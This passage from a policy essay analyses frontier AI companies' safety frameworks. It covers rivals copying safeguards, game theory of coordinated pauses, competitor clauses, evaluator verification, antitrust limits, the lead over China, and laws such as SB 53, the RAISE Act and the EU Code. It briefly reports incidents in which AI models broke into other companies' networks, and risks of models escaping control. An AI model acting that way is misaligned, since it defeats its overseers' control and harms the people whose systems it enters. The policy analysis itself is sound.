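He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. Leading should therefore be compared with following closely, rather than with leaving the field. Suppose a leader's example cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%, but leading also speeds up the race, which raises the risk by 8%. The overall reduction is about 3%. In second place, the company's example might be only half as strong, cutting the risk by 5%, but the company might speed up the race so little that the risk rises by only 1%. The overall reduction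 is then about 4%, so second place is better. If leading raises the risk by only 4%, the overall reduction from leading is more than 6%, and leading is better.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the history of the frameworks gives Mowshowitz some support. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model, and OpenAI adopted a similar policy anyway. Amodei also said at the CFR event that other companies sometimes do something great and Anthropic follows them. Both cases concern practices that are fairly easy to adopt, though, and a company in second place may find it harder to persuade others to copy a burdensome one.

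### Copying the visible parts

Karnofsky has changed his mind about how the race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and the policies to then improve their behavior regardless of other circumstances. He now expects many companies to adopt frameworks, but only some to have staff who believe in the purpose and therefore do good work under them. The other companies would then feel pressure to match the parts of that work that outsiders can see.

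In the earlier example, Alder's staff care about biological attacks, and Birch copied Alder's policy to reassure customers. Suppose Alder publishes the results of testing its filter in twenty languages, and a large customer asks Birch for the same figures. Birch runs the tests, and its engineers discover that their filter misses questions in Portuguese. Birch is now safer, although nobody changed its policy. But Alder also spends months checking which employees can reach the model's weights. No customer sees that work, so Birch doesn't copy it.

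This model fits the evidence better than the older one, because it explains why companies with similar documents behave so differently and why security has lagged. Under this model, the whole industry depends on a few companies with committed staff, and on outsiders who look at what companies do instead of what they write. Karnofsky says the strength of the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. He hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but the first Risk Report was then only a few weeks old.

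Rivals can also copy a retreat, and Williams and Freund fear that they will do so without adding anything like the Risk Reports in return. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this had already happened and that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support that view, because by August 2025, half a year before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if rivals did less. They may have copied the broader exception that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, or they may have wanted the same freedom.

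Weaker practices may spread more easily than stronger ones, because a company saves money as soon as it drops an expensive safeguard but needs some reward before it will copy one. Anthropic's current policy offsets this slightly with a promise to make a significant effort to match any rival that has more effective safeguards. Williams and Freund would like other companies to promise the same. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that the rival's safeguards are better and can match them at a similar cost. Anthropic will rarely have such evidence about a rival's internal security.

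## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

Competition can't lead companies to adopt a safeguard that costs them more than it brings in, and holding back a valuable model is usually the most expensive safeguard. A company might still hold one back if it were confident that its rivals would too.

Suppose three companies are close to building a model that can do AI research by itself, and the most careful one stops for a year to learn how to control it. The other two get there a few months later with weaker protections. The pause has delayed the danger only slightly, and the careful company has lost customers and researchers to its rivals. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its promise to keep its own risk low whatever others do, although it said in its July 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

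The argument is less decisive when the danger is that a company's own model will escape control. If each of the three models independently has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 8.7%, and withdrawing one model cuts it to 5.9% even if the others carry on. That benefit disappears if the pause makes the two rivals stronger or more reckless, to the point where each one's chance of causing a disaster rises to 4.5%. The value of pausing therefore depends heavily on how rivals react, which conditional promises try to change. Each company says it will hold back if the others do, which should make all of them less afraid of losing ground.

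### Three games

Whether such a promise works depends on what the companies want. Imagine two companies that each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how much a company values each outcome, counting its profits and its own interest in avoiding a catastrophe:

| Outcome for a company | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Rival that prefers a race |
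|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, each company prefers joint restraint and races only out of fear that the other will. Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, which averages 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, which averages *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good once *p* reaches two thirds. A company that puts the probability at 60% will race, but it will hold back if a believable promise from its rival raises that estimate to 70%. Such promises need no enforcement, because neither company gains by breaking its word when it expects the other to hold back.

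In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because a company that fully believes its rival's promise to hold back still does better by racing.

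A penalty can change this. If racing costs a company 1.5 in fines or lost customers, its payoff is 2.5 when it races alone and 0.5 when its rival races too. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which holding back is at least as good as racing once *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, reaches one half.

Quick detection can help too. Suppose the numbers in the dilemma are what a company gets each month for a year, and that a company responds to cheating by racing for the rest of the year. If both hold back all year, each gets 36. A company that cheats from the start gets only 26 if it is caught after one month, but 38 if it escapes notice for seven. Even with quick detection, a company still gains by cheating in the last month, because the other has no time left to respond. That is a serious weakness if the race ends with one company too far ahead to catch.

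The last column describes a rival that would rather race even if everyone else agreed to stop, perhaps because it is slightly behind and a halt would keep it there. A company with assurance-game preferences can expect this rival to race, so it races too. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma would sign a perfectly enforceable agreement to stop, but this rival would refuse, so someone would have to compensate or compel it to get it to stop.

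### Which game the companies are playing

Karnofsky strongly believes that the current AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declined to name them. He doesn't see better coordination as a key goal of the frameworks.

His observation fits both games, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The games differ in whether a company would sign an enforceable agreement that stopped everyone. Governments could help companies that would sign by enforcing the agreement, but they would have to impose restraint on companies that wouldn't.

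Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's retreat from its promise would make later agreements harder is strongest if the race is an assurance game, because anything that lowers a rival's estimate of *p* can then start a race that nobody wanted. If Karnofsky is right about at least one important rival, the old promise wasn't preventing a race. Lifland and his colleagues would rather find out what others want than assume it. They recommend pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate.

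OpenAI's statements in September 2026 gave the critics some support. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the leaders of the main American companies to agree on a plan for the risks. Altman said a 10% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable and that companies shouldn't push capabilities much further without more progress on safety. He had reportedly told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other companies, but that it was unclear whether all would agree. Two days later, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that he accepted that a shift towards safety would involve a trade-off.

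These statements are what one would expect from a company that prefers joint restraint, but a company that hoped to race while others held back might say the same things. Even one large developer with the preferences in the last column could make the others race, whatever OpenAI wants.

A joint halt preserves the leaders' sales and position, which makes it attractive to them and unattractive to developers trying to catch up. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, remarked that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in.

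### Competitor clauses

Some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its commitments if rivals proceed without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current policy also requires more caution in some cases where rivals are careful or far behind.

The table compares these provisions with METR's original proposal. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it uses the frameworks they published in 2025.

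| | Starting point | How rivals' conduct changes it | What the company has to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Hold back when scaling is unsafe | May continue if others' scaling poses an unacceptable risk and all other ways of preventing it have failed | Its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Follow its own plans | Must delay if necessary when it is clearly ahead, or when all close rivals can show that they have contained the risk | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', and what it has done to get regulation |
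| OpenAI, 2025 | Meet its own safeguard requirements | May lower them if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It has changed its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Follow safeguards it recommends to the whole industry | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No specific announcement |

METR meant its exception to be unpleasant to use. A company first had to campaign intensively for regulation, and it had to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate catastrophic risk. Few chief executives would want to say that, so rivals could expect a company with this clause to hold back as long as it could, and they would have warning when it stopped.

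Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, now thinks the wording assumed that tests would give much clearer evidence of danger than they do. A company with ambiguous test results can't honestly say that catastrophe is imminent. He expects that if a company invoked the clause today, nobody would be alarmed, and other companies would learn that they could drop an inconvenient commitment without consequences.

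OpenAI's clause has conditions meant to prevent a general loosening of safeguards. The company must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The second condition still allows large reductions. If three companies' safeguards score 90, 85 and 40 on some scale, the first two could both drop to 41 and still be more protective than the third. Preventing a general loosening therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

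That condition also makes more sense for misuse than for a model that causes harm by itself. A rival's unreliable model doesn't make OpenAI's model more reliable, so the clause should almost never excuse weaker protection against loss of control.

Google DeepMind's provision leaves it the most discretion. The company reasonably warns that some measures, such as protecting weights from theft, do much less good if only one company takes them. But rivals can learn from the provision only that Google DeepMind's actions may depend on what everyone else does.

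Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't say how long a significant lead is. If two months counts, the promise guarantees at most about two months of delay.

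The other situation is closer to an assurance game. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it does. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there were five, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong enough evidence about each, it would have enough evidence about all five only 33% of the time. If four are careful and the fifth is not, the promise doesn't apply, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that the policy doesn't cover.

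If every company adopted Anthropic's provisions, they could all hold back, each pointing to the others' strong safeguards, or all race, each correctly noting that the others hadn't shown theirs. Both outcomes comply with the policy, so it doesn't help companies move from racing to holding back. Under METR's version, companies would begin by holding back, and one would have to make an embarrassing announcement to start the race. The default therefore matters a lot when companies know little about one another, and Anthropic reversed its default in February 2026.

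Anthropic calls its provisions "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The promises may soon matter, because Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold. But neither delay seems likely to become mandatory. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show, and several developers haven't published a framework that Anthropic could use as evidence.

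### How to tell whether a rival is holding back

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it has started a training run or how much it uses a new model for research. Companies must mostly rely on what their rivals tell them about these activities.

A public promise of restraint reveals little if a company that intends to race would make it too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is holding back. If 95% of companies that hold back would announce restraint, and 80% of those that secretly race would announce it too, an announcement raises the chance only to 54%, below the two thirds needed in the assurance game. Now suppose an evaluator inside the rival confirms restraint in 90% of cases where it is real and in 20% of cases where it isn't. The evaluator's confirmation would raise the chance from 50% to 82%.

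This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitments about pace verifiable. An evaluator that works at several companies can check each one without passing its secrets to the others, and METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-November. But evaluators need access to more than a company's safety report, which could leave out a training run. They must also be able to tell rivals quickly what they found. Anthropic removed much of the evidence about its own pace from METR's published assessment, but a short statement of whether a company had kept to an agreed limit would reveal far less than that evidence.

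### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Amodei's September plan has three steps, though he says they needn't happen in order. The first is embedded evaluators. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Under this "pacing", companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stresses that this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

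The second step may conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to give customers less. An agreement to release better models later looks a lot like one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Nine days after he published his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The filing shows that companies risk being sued even for discussing an agreement in public, though it doesn't prove that one existed.

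AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

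The suspicion has a basis in history. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Another expert quoted there points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

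Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert asked for prompt replies, which makes sense when companies' leads last only months. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests.

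How much room AI companies need under antitrust law depends on what they want to do together. Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge, or warning one another about a new jailbreak, probably doesn't reduce competition much. An agreement that nobody will begin a larger training run before June plainly does, and joint restraint would require agreements of that kind. Making a conditional promise more precise reassures rivals, but it also makes the promise more closely resemble an offer to enter an illegal agreement. Government approval would solve this, but the restraint would then no longer be purely voluntary.

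### How rivals responded to Anthropic's delay

Anthropic avoided the legal problem in November by acting on its own to delay the pretraining of its next model, without making the delay conditional on what others did. The delay is therefore an imperfect test of joint restraint, but it can still show whether one company's caution makes others more willing to be cautious.

OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports no delay at OpenAI matching Anthropic's. OpenAI had already shown, by delaying training in September, that it would slow down after an incident.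 Lotz adds that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's answer fits an assurance game, in which a company waits for common rules before it gives anything up. It fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since a company can endorse limits for everyone without giving anything up while a rival is delaying. A few days is also too little time for a company to rearrange a training schedule. It would be better evidence if a rival let evaluators confirm a delay of its own, or visibly hurried to use Anthropic's six weeks.

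The delay may still have been a reasonable first move. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and better security is useful whatever its rivals do. In the assurance game, suppose that these advantages raise the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5. Holding back is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least one third, instead of two thirds. Companies that don't trust each other could start with short delays and move to longer ones as they see others reciprocate. But a delay that sacrifices little is also a weak signal. Lifland estimates that this one postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so a company that would never accept a pause that seriously set it back might still announce one like it.

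### The lead over Chinese developers

Even if every American company agreed to hold back, developers elsewhere could carry on. ABC News reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead, or less if research continued during the delay.

Amodei argues that a general pause would be undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His critics mostly accept that America's lead over China limits how long it can wait. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as chip controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and would probably require an international agreement.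 He objects that Amodei rarely mentions such agreements in his November essay.

The disagreement is mainly about how long the safety work would take. American companies could pause together and stay ahead of China if a few months of work on security and alignment would remove most of the danger, but not if it would take five years. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but his highest estimate of the American lead is one year. To get that time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, let China catch up, or persuade China to slow down as well.

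The first and last of these may conflict. Export controls on advanced chips can lengthen the lead, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement on safety. But a country that is behind and expects to stay there under the agreement has the same reason to prefer a race as a company in that position. The controls could also push China toward an agreement, if it came to believe that it would lose a race anyway and had more to gain from a deal. If China turned out to be determined to race whatever it was offered, Lifland's plan would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

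Smaller steps could reveal what China wants without risking much of the lead. Amodei welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September. The hotline could give each government some practice in judging whether the other tells the truth about its own accidents, though it doesn't restrain either of them.

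## Turning voluntary practice into law

A company that would rather race than stop has no reason to sign an agreement with its rivals, but a law can bind it without its consent. Advocates of the frameworks hoped from the start that laws would follow. A few companies would try a practice, show that it was feasible and train people to carry it out. Legislators would then require it of every company, including those that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

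### The testbed argument

A rule that restricts AI models according to what they can do has to specify which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections each dangerous ability calls for. In 2023 METR argued that companies could try out answers to these questions quickly and change the ones that failed, and that regulators could then start from existing practice and hire people who had already done the work. METR didn't want regulators simply to copy the frameworks, because it expected outsiders to ask for more safety than developers would impose on themselves.

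Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that if 80% of companies have committed to a safety standard and the other 20% are charging ahead recklessly, governments are very good at solving the problem because the solution is obvious. He also thought early successes would make later ones easier, citing research that American presidents tend to gain influence when they get their plans through Congress. He had seen more progress from approaching companies first, though he wanted to press governments at the same time.

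A precedent makes it much easier to require what most companies already do, but not much easier to require more. Costs help explain this, and why a reckless minority might be easy to regulate. Suppose a filter for weapons information costs $50 million a year, and four of five companies already have one. A law requiring the filter costs those four nothing extra and takes away the fifth company's advantage, so only the fifth has a reason to fight it. If a legislator instead wants a better filter that costs $100 million a year, all five companies would have to spend more, so all five have a reason to lobby against the bill.

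Karnofsky thought that governments eager to reduce AI risk would treat the companies' practices as a minimum and build on them. If governments had little interest in doing so, he thought those practices might be the best anyone could get.

This route therefore works only if legislators adopt the substance of the frameworks, such as tests, safeguards and the willingness to wait, and not only the idea of a published document. The level that companies reach voluntarily has to become a minimum that later laws can raise. The laws also have to take effect before the models they are meant for are obsolete or out of control.

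### What three sets of rules require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes before signing the final version in March 2026. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter covers catastrophic risk.

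| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above similar thresholds, if their models operate in New York | Companies that sign, for models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
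| Documents | A public framework, reviewed yearly, and a public report with each new model | A public framework and filings with the state's regulator | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safeguards or pauses | None specified, but a company must follow its own framework | None specified, but a company must follow its own framework | A company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
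| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Status in December 2026 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |

Both thresholds are measured in operations, the single arithmetic steps of training, and the European threshold is a tenth of the American one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Californian law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the American threshold, even if it has no product to sell yet. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and to protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025).

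Because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no customers would have to report incidents in California but wouldn't need a framework. This gap matters for Hubinger's argument because such a start-up could easily belong to the reckless 20%.

New York's version gives more power to a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act. The department might therefore make the duties more specific without a new law. It will also need staff who understand frontier models, and experience with the voluntary frameworks is one of the few sources of that expertise.

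The maximum fines differ enormously. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine is about ten minutes of revenue. No company of that size would delay a valuable model just to avoid paying $1 million, or even $3 million, although it could commit several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

The European rules are also the only ones of the three that come close to requiring a pause. Companies that sign the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although the AI Act still applies to it. Chinese developers that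 offer such models in Europe have the same duties under the act.

### Evidence of borrowing

The rules' resemblance to the frameworks doesn't prove that legislators borrowed from them, since both might be based on advice from the same experts or on older rules for dangerous industries. The drafting history is better evidence of where the rules came from.

The link between voluntary practice and law is strongest in California. The opening findings of *SB 53* (2025) state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The act therefore requires large developers to publish frameworks. This reasoning is nearly identical to Hubinger's about a majority that complies and a minority that falls short.

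Californian interest in the idea also came very early, before companies had shown that frameworks worked. METR's 2023 proposal cited a state senator's press release and a speech by Britain's technology secretary, both of which discussed responsible scaling. At that point only Anthropic had published a framework, and nobody had tested one in practice for long. The later spread of frameworks probably made a law easier to pass, but it can't have been the origin of the idea in California.

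MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how negotiators replaced much of the New York bill's original text with California's but kept several important provisions of their own. The original bill required a developer to have spent more than $100 million on computing and exceeded 10²⁶ operations, while the final act follows California's definition of which models are covered. New York is good evidence that a precedent spreads, but weak evidence that the companies influenced the state separately, since its lawmakers had a finished statute to copy.

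The influence of voluntary frameworks on European rules is harder to judge. Under the Code, companies define risk levels largely by what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and plan safeguards for them. These levels are very close to capability thresholds. A commenter in the online discussion of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the Code as the method of Responsible Scaling Policies in the language of the EU. Developers, along with many other groups, also took part in the consultation, so they had a chance to pass on their ideas. But the European Union had begun writing its AI Act before any company had a framework, so it would probably have regulated these models in some form anyway.

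### A duty to have a framework

Karnofsky concluded in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation that has passed, or come close to passing, consists of requiring companies to have something like an RSP. But he didn't think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. He found that policymakers cared a great deal about what companies could do without slowing down much.

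In the United States, the fate of two stronger bills supports him. SB 1047, California's earlier attempt, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. SB 53 does much the same, so its lighter duties probably help explain why he signed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final act doesn't include it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final act as narrower and less punitive.

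Hochul complained that the original New York bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Testing the frameworks in practice was supposed to supply that detail. If several companies had agreed on a clear test for when a model is too dangerous to release, she would have had less to object to. Instead, Anthropic had spent months unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold. What people learned about thresholds during the voluntary stage made a ban harder to write.

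Filters that block help with biological weapons are harder for advocates to explain. At least two leading companies already run such classifiers, and Anthropic has cut the extra computation its own need to about 1%. According to the testbed argument, these filters should be among the easiest safeguards to require, yet neither American law specifically requires them. Part of the reason may be timing, since Anthropic published the more efficient design after California had passed its law. Legislators may also have good reason not to write a particular technique into a statute, because a better one might replace it within a year. They could still require a result, such as resistance to attack by independent testers.

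A law that only holds a company to its own framework can also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose Alder and Birch, the careful company and its imitator from the earlier example, are both subject to SB 53. Alder's framework promises to test its filter in twenty languages before every launch, so if Alder misses one language, it has broken the law. Birch deletes every specific promise the law doesn't require and writes that it will "conduct appropriate testing". Both frameworks satisfy the law, but Alder now has a reason to copy Birch's wording.

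SB 53 does little to stop a company from dropping a safety commitment, as Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and about eight weeks later Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause unilaterally. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The commitment may also never have been part of the framework that California could enforce, because Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

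The European Code is a partial exception to Karnofsky's finding, as the commenter pointed out to him. Signatories have agreed to a condition for proceeding and must meet a security goal for protecting their models. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lenient criteria could pass nearly any model unless the AI Office challenges them. The Office's power to impose fines began only in August 2026 under the act's timetable, so there has been little time to see how strict it will be.

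By the time version 3.0 was discussed, Hubinger had become much more pessimistic. He said his original argument had depended heavily on the frameworks turning into regulation, which he now considered "extremely unlikely to happen". He thought people should give that theory less weight, and said the new policy relied on transparency instead. His 2023 plan needed governments to block dangerous models until developers could show that they understood them. California already had a law, SB 53, but it doesn't do this.

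Karnofsky kept more of the original hope but made it less ambitious. He now expects companies to adopt safeguards that don't slow them down, and laws to require more of these over time. He still wants frameworks to recommend stronger measures for the whole industry. One of the 2023 replies to Hubinger had similarly suggested separate policies for what a company would do alone and what it would do under an agreement. Separating the two shows legislators how much further a company thinks everyone should go. But it doesn't show them how the stronger measures work in practice, as a testbed would, because nobody has tried them.

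### The White House Accord

The federal government first responded to the break-ins of 2026 with another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, did not sign.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

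The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company says it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical controls |
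| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. On New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of its five commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails, and the last is only an aim. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, and eight of the twenty companies that signed them had not published a framework when it passed.

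The controls are a sensible response to the recent incidents, in which models broke into other companies' networks. They respond less to the biological dangers that most frameworks emphasise. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

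A later law could draw on the Accord, as California drew on the frameworks. If all six companies have auditors by January, none can easily argue that hiring one is impossible. But the White House AI task force may prefer not to go beyond the Accord. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) stated that the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

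### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. He wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, and that safety advocates had concentrated on them because nothing more felt possible. He argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a system that changes everything.

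His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail. They are proposals and bind nobody. Most of them already have some voluntary precedent:

| Principle | What the law would require | Nearest voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or uses a new one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Anthropic's regular Risk Reports |
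| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block a model | Tests by outsiders who have no power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's at every frontier company | Arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a wait before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
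| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Anthropic's delay to its next model's pretraining |

Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. This is the testbed argument again, but with much less time for testing. California's law took effect more than two years after the first framework. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait in the same essay as the request for Congress to consider a waiting period, so nobody had time to learn whether the wait works or what its drawbacks are.

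The waiting period shows how a voluntary practice could become a legal minimum. Anthropic waits 14 days, but Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for legislation. A company that fears losing its lead might accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, so legislators who look only at current practice may require too little.

The power to block a model is the largest departure from the state laws. It would cover training and internal use as well as public release, and Amodei wants a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The government, rather than the company that profits from the model, would decide whether it is too dangerous. But the government would still have to determine how much risk is unacceptable, and the tests are no clearer to a regulator than to Anthropic.

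Amodei wants a law for much the same reason Hubinger did in 2023. He wrote that even if most frontier companies operate completely safely, the defection of a single one is enough to put the public at risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to add details in two proposals, one on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December and one on the pace of development by 15 January. The company says it will explain why if it decides not to publish the second.

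### Whether a federal law should override state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules for one model. Trump used this argument in an executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. The order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

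The order binds the agencies but doesn't repeal any state's law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. An agency can ask a court to strike down a state law, but a general override has to come from Congress.

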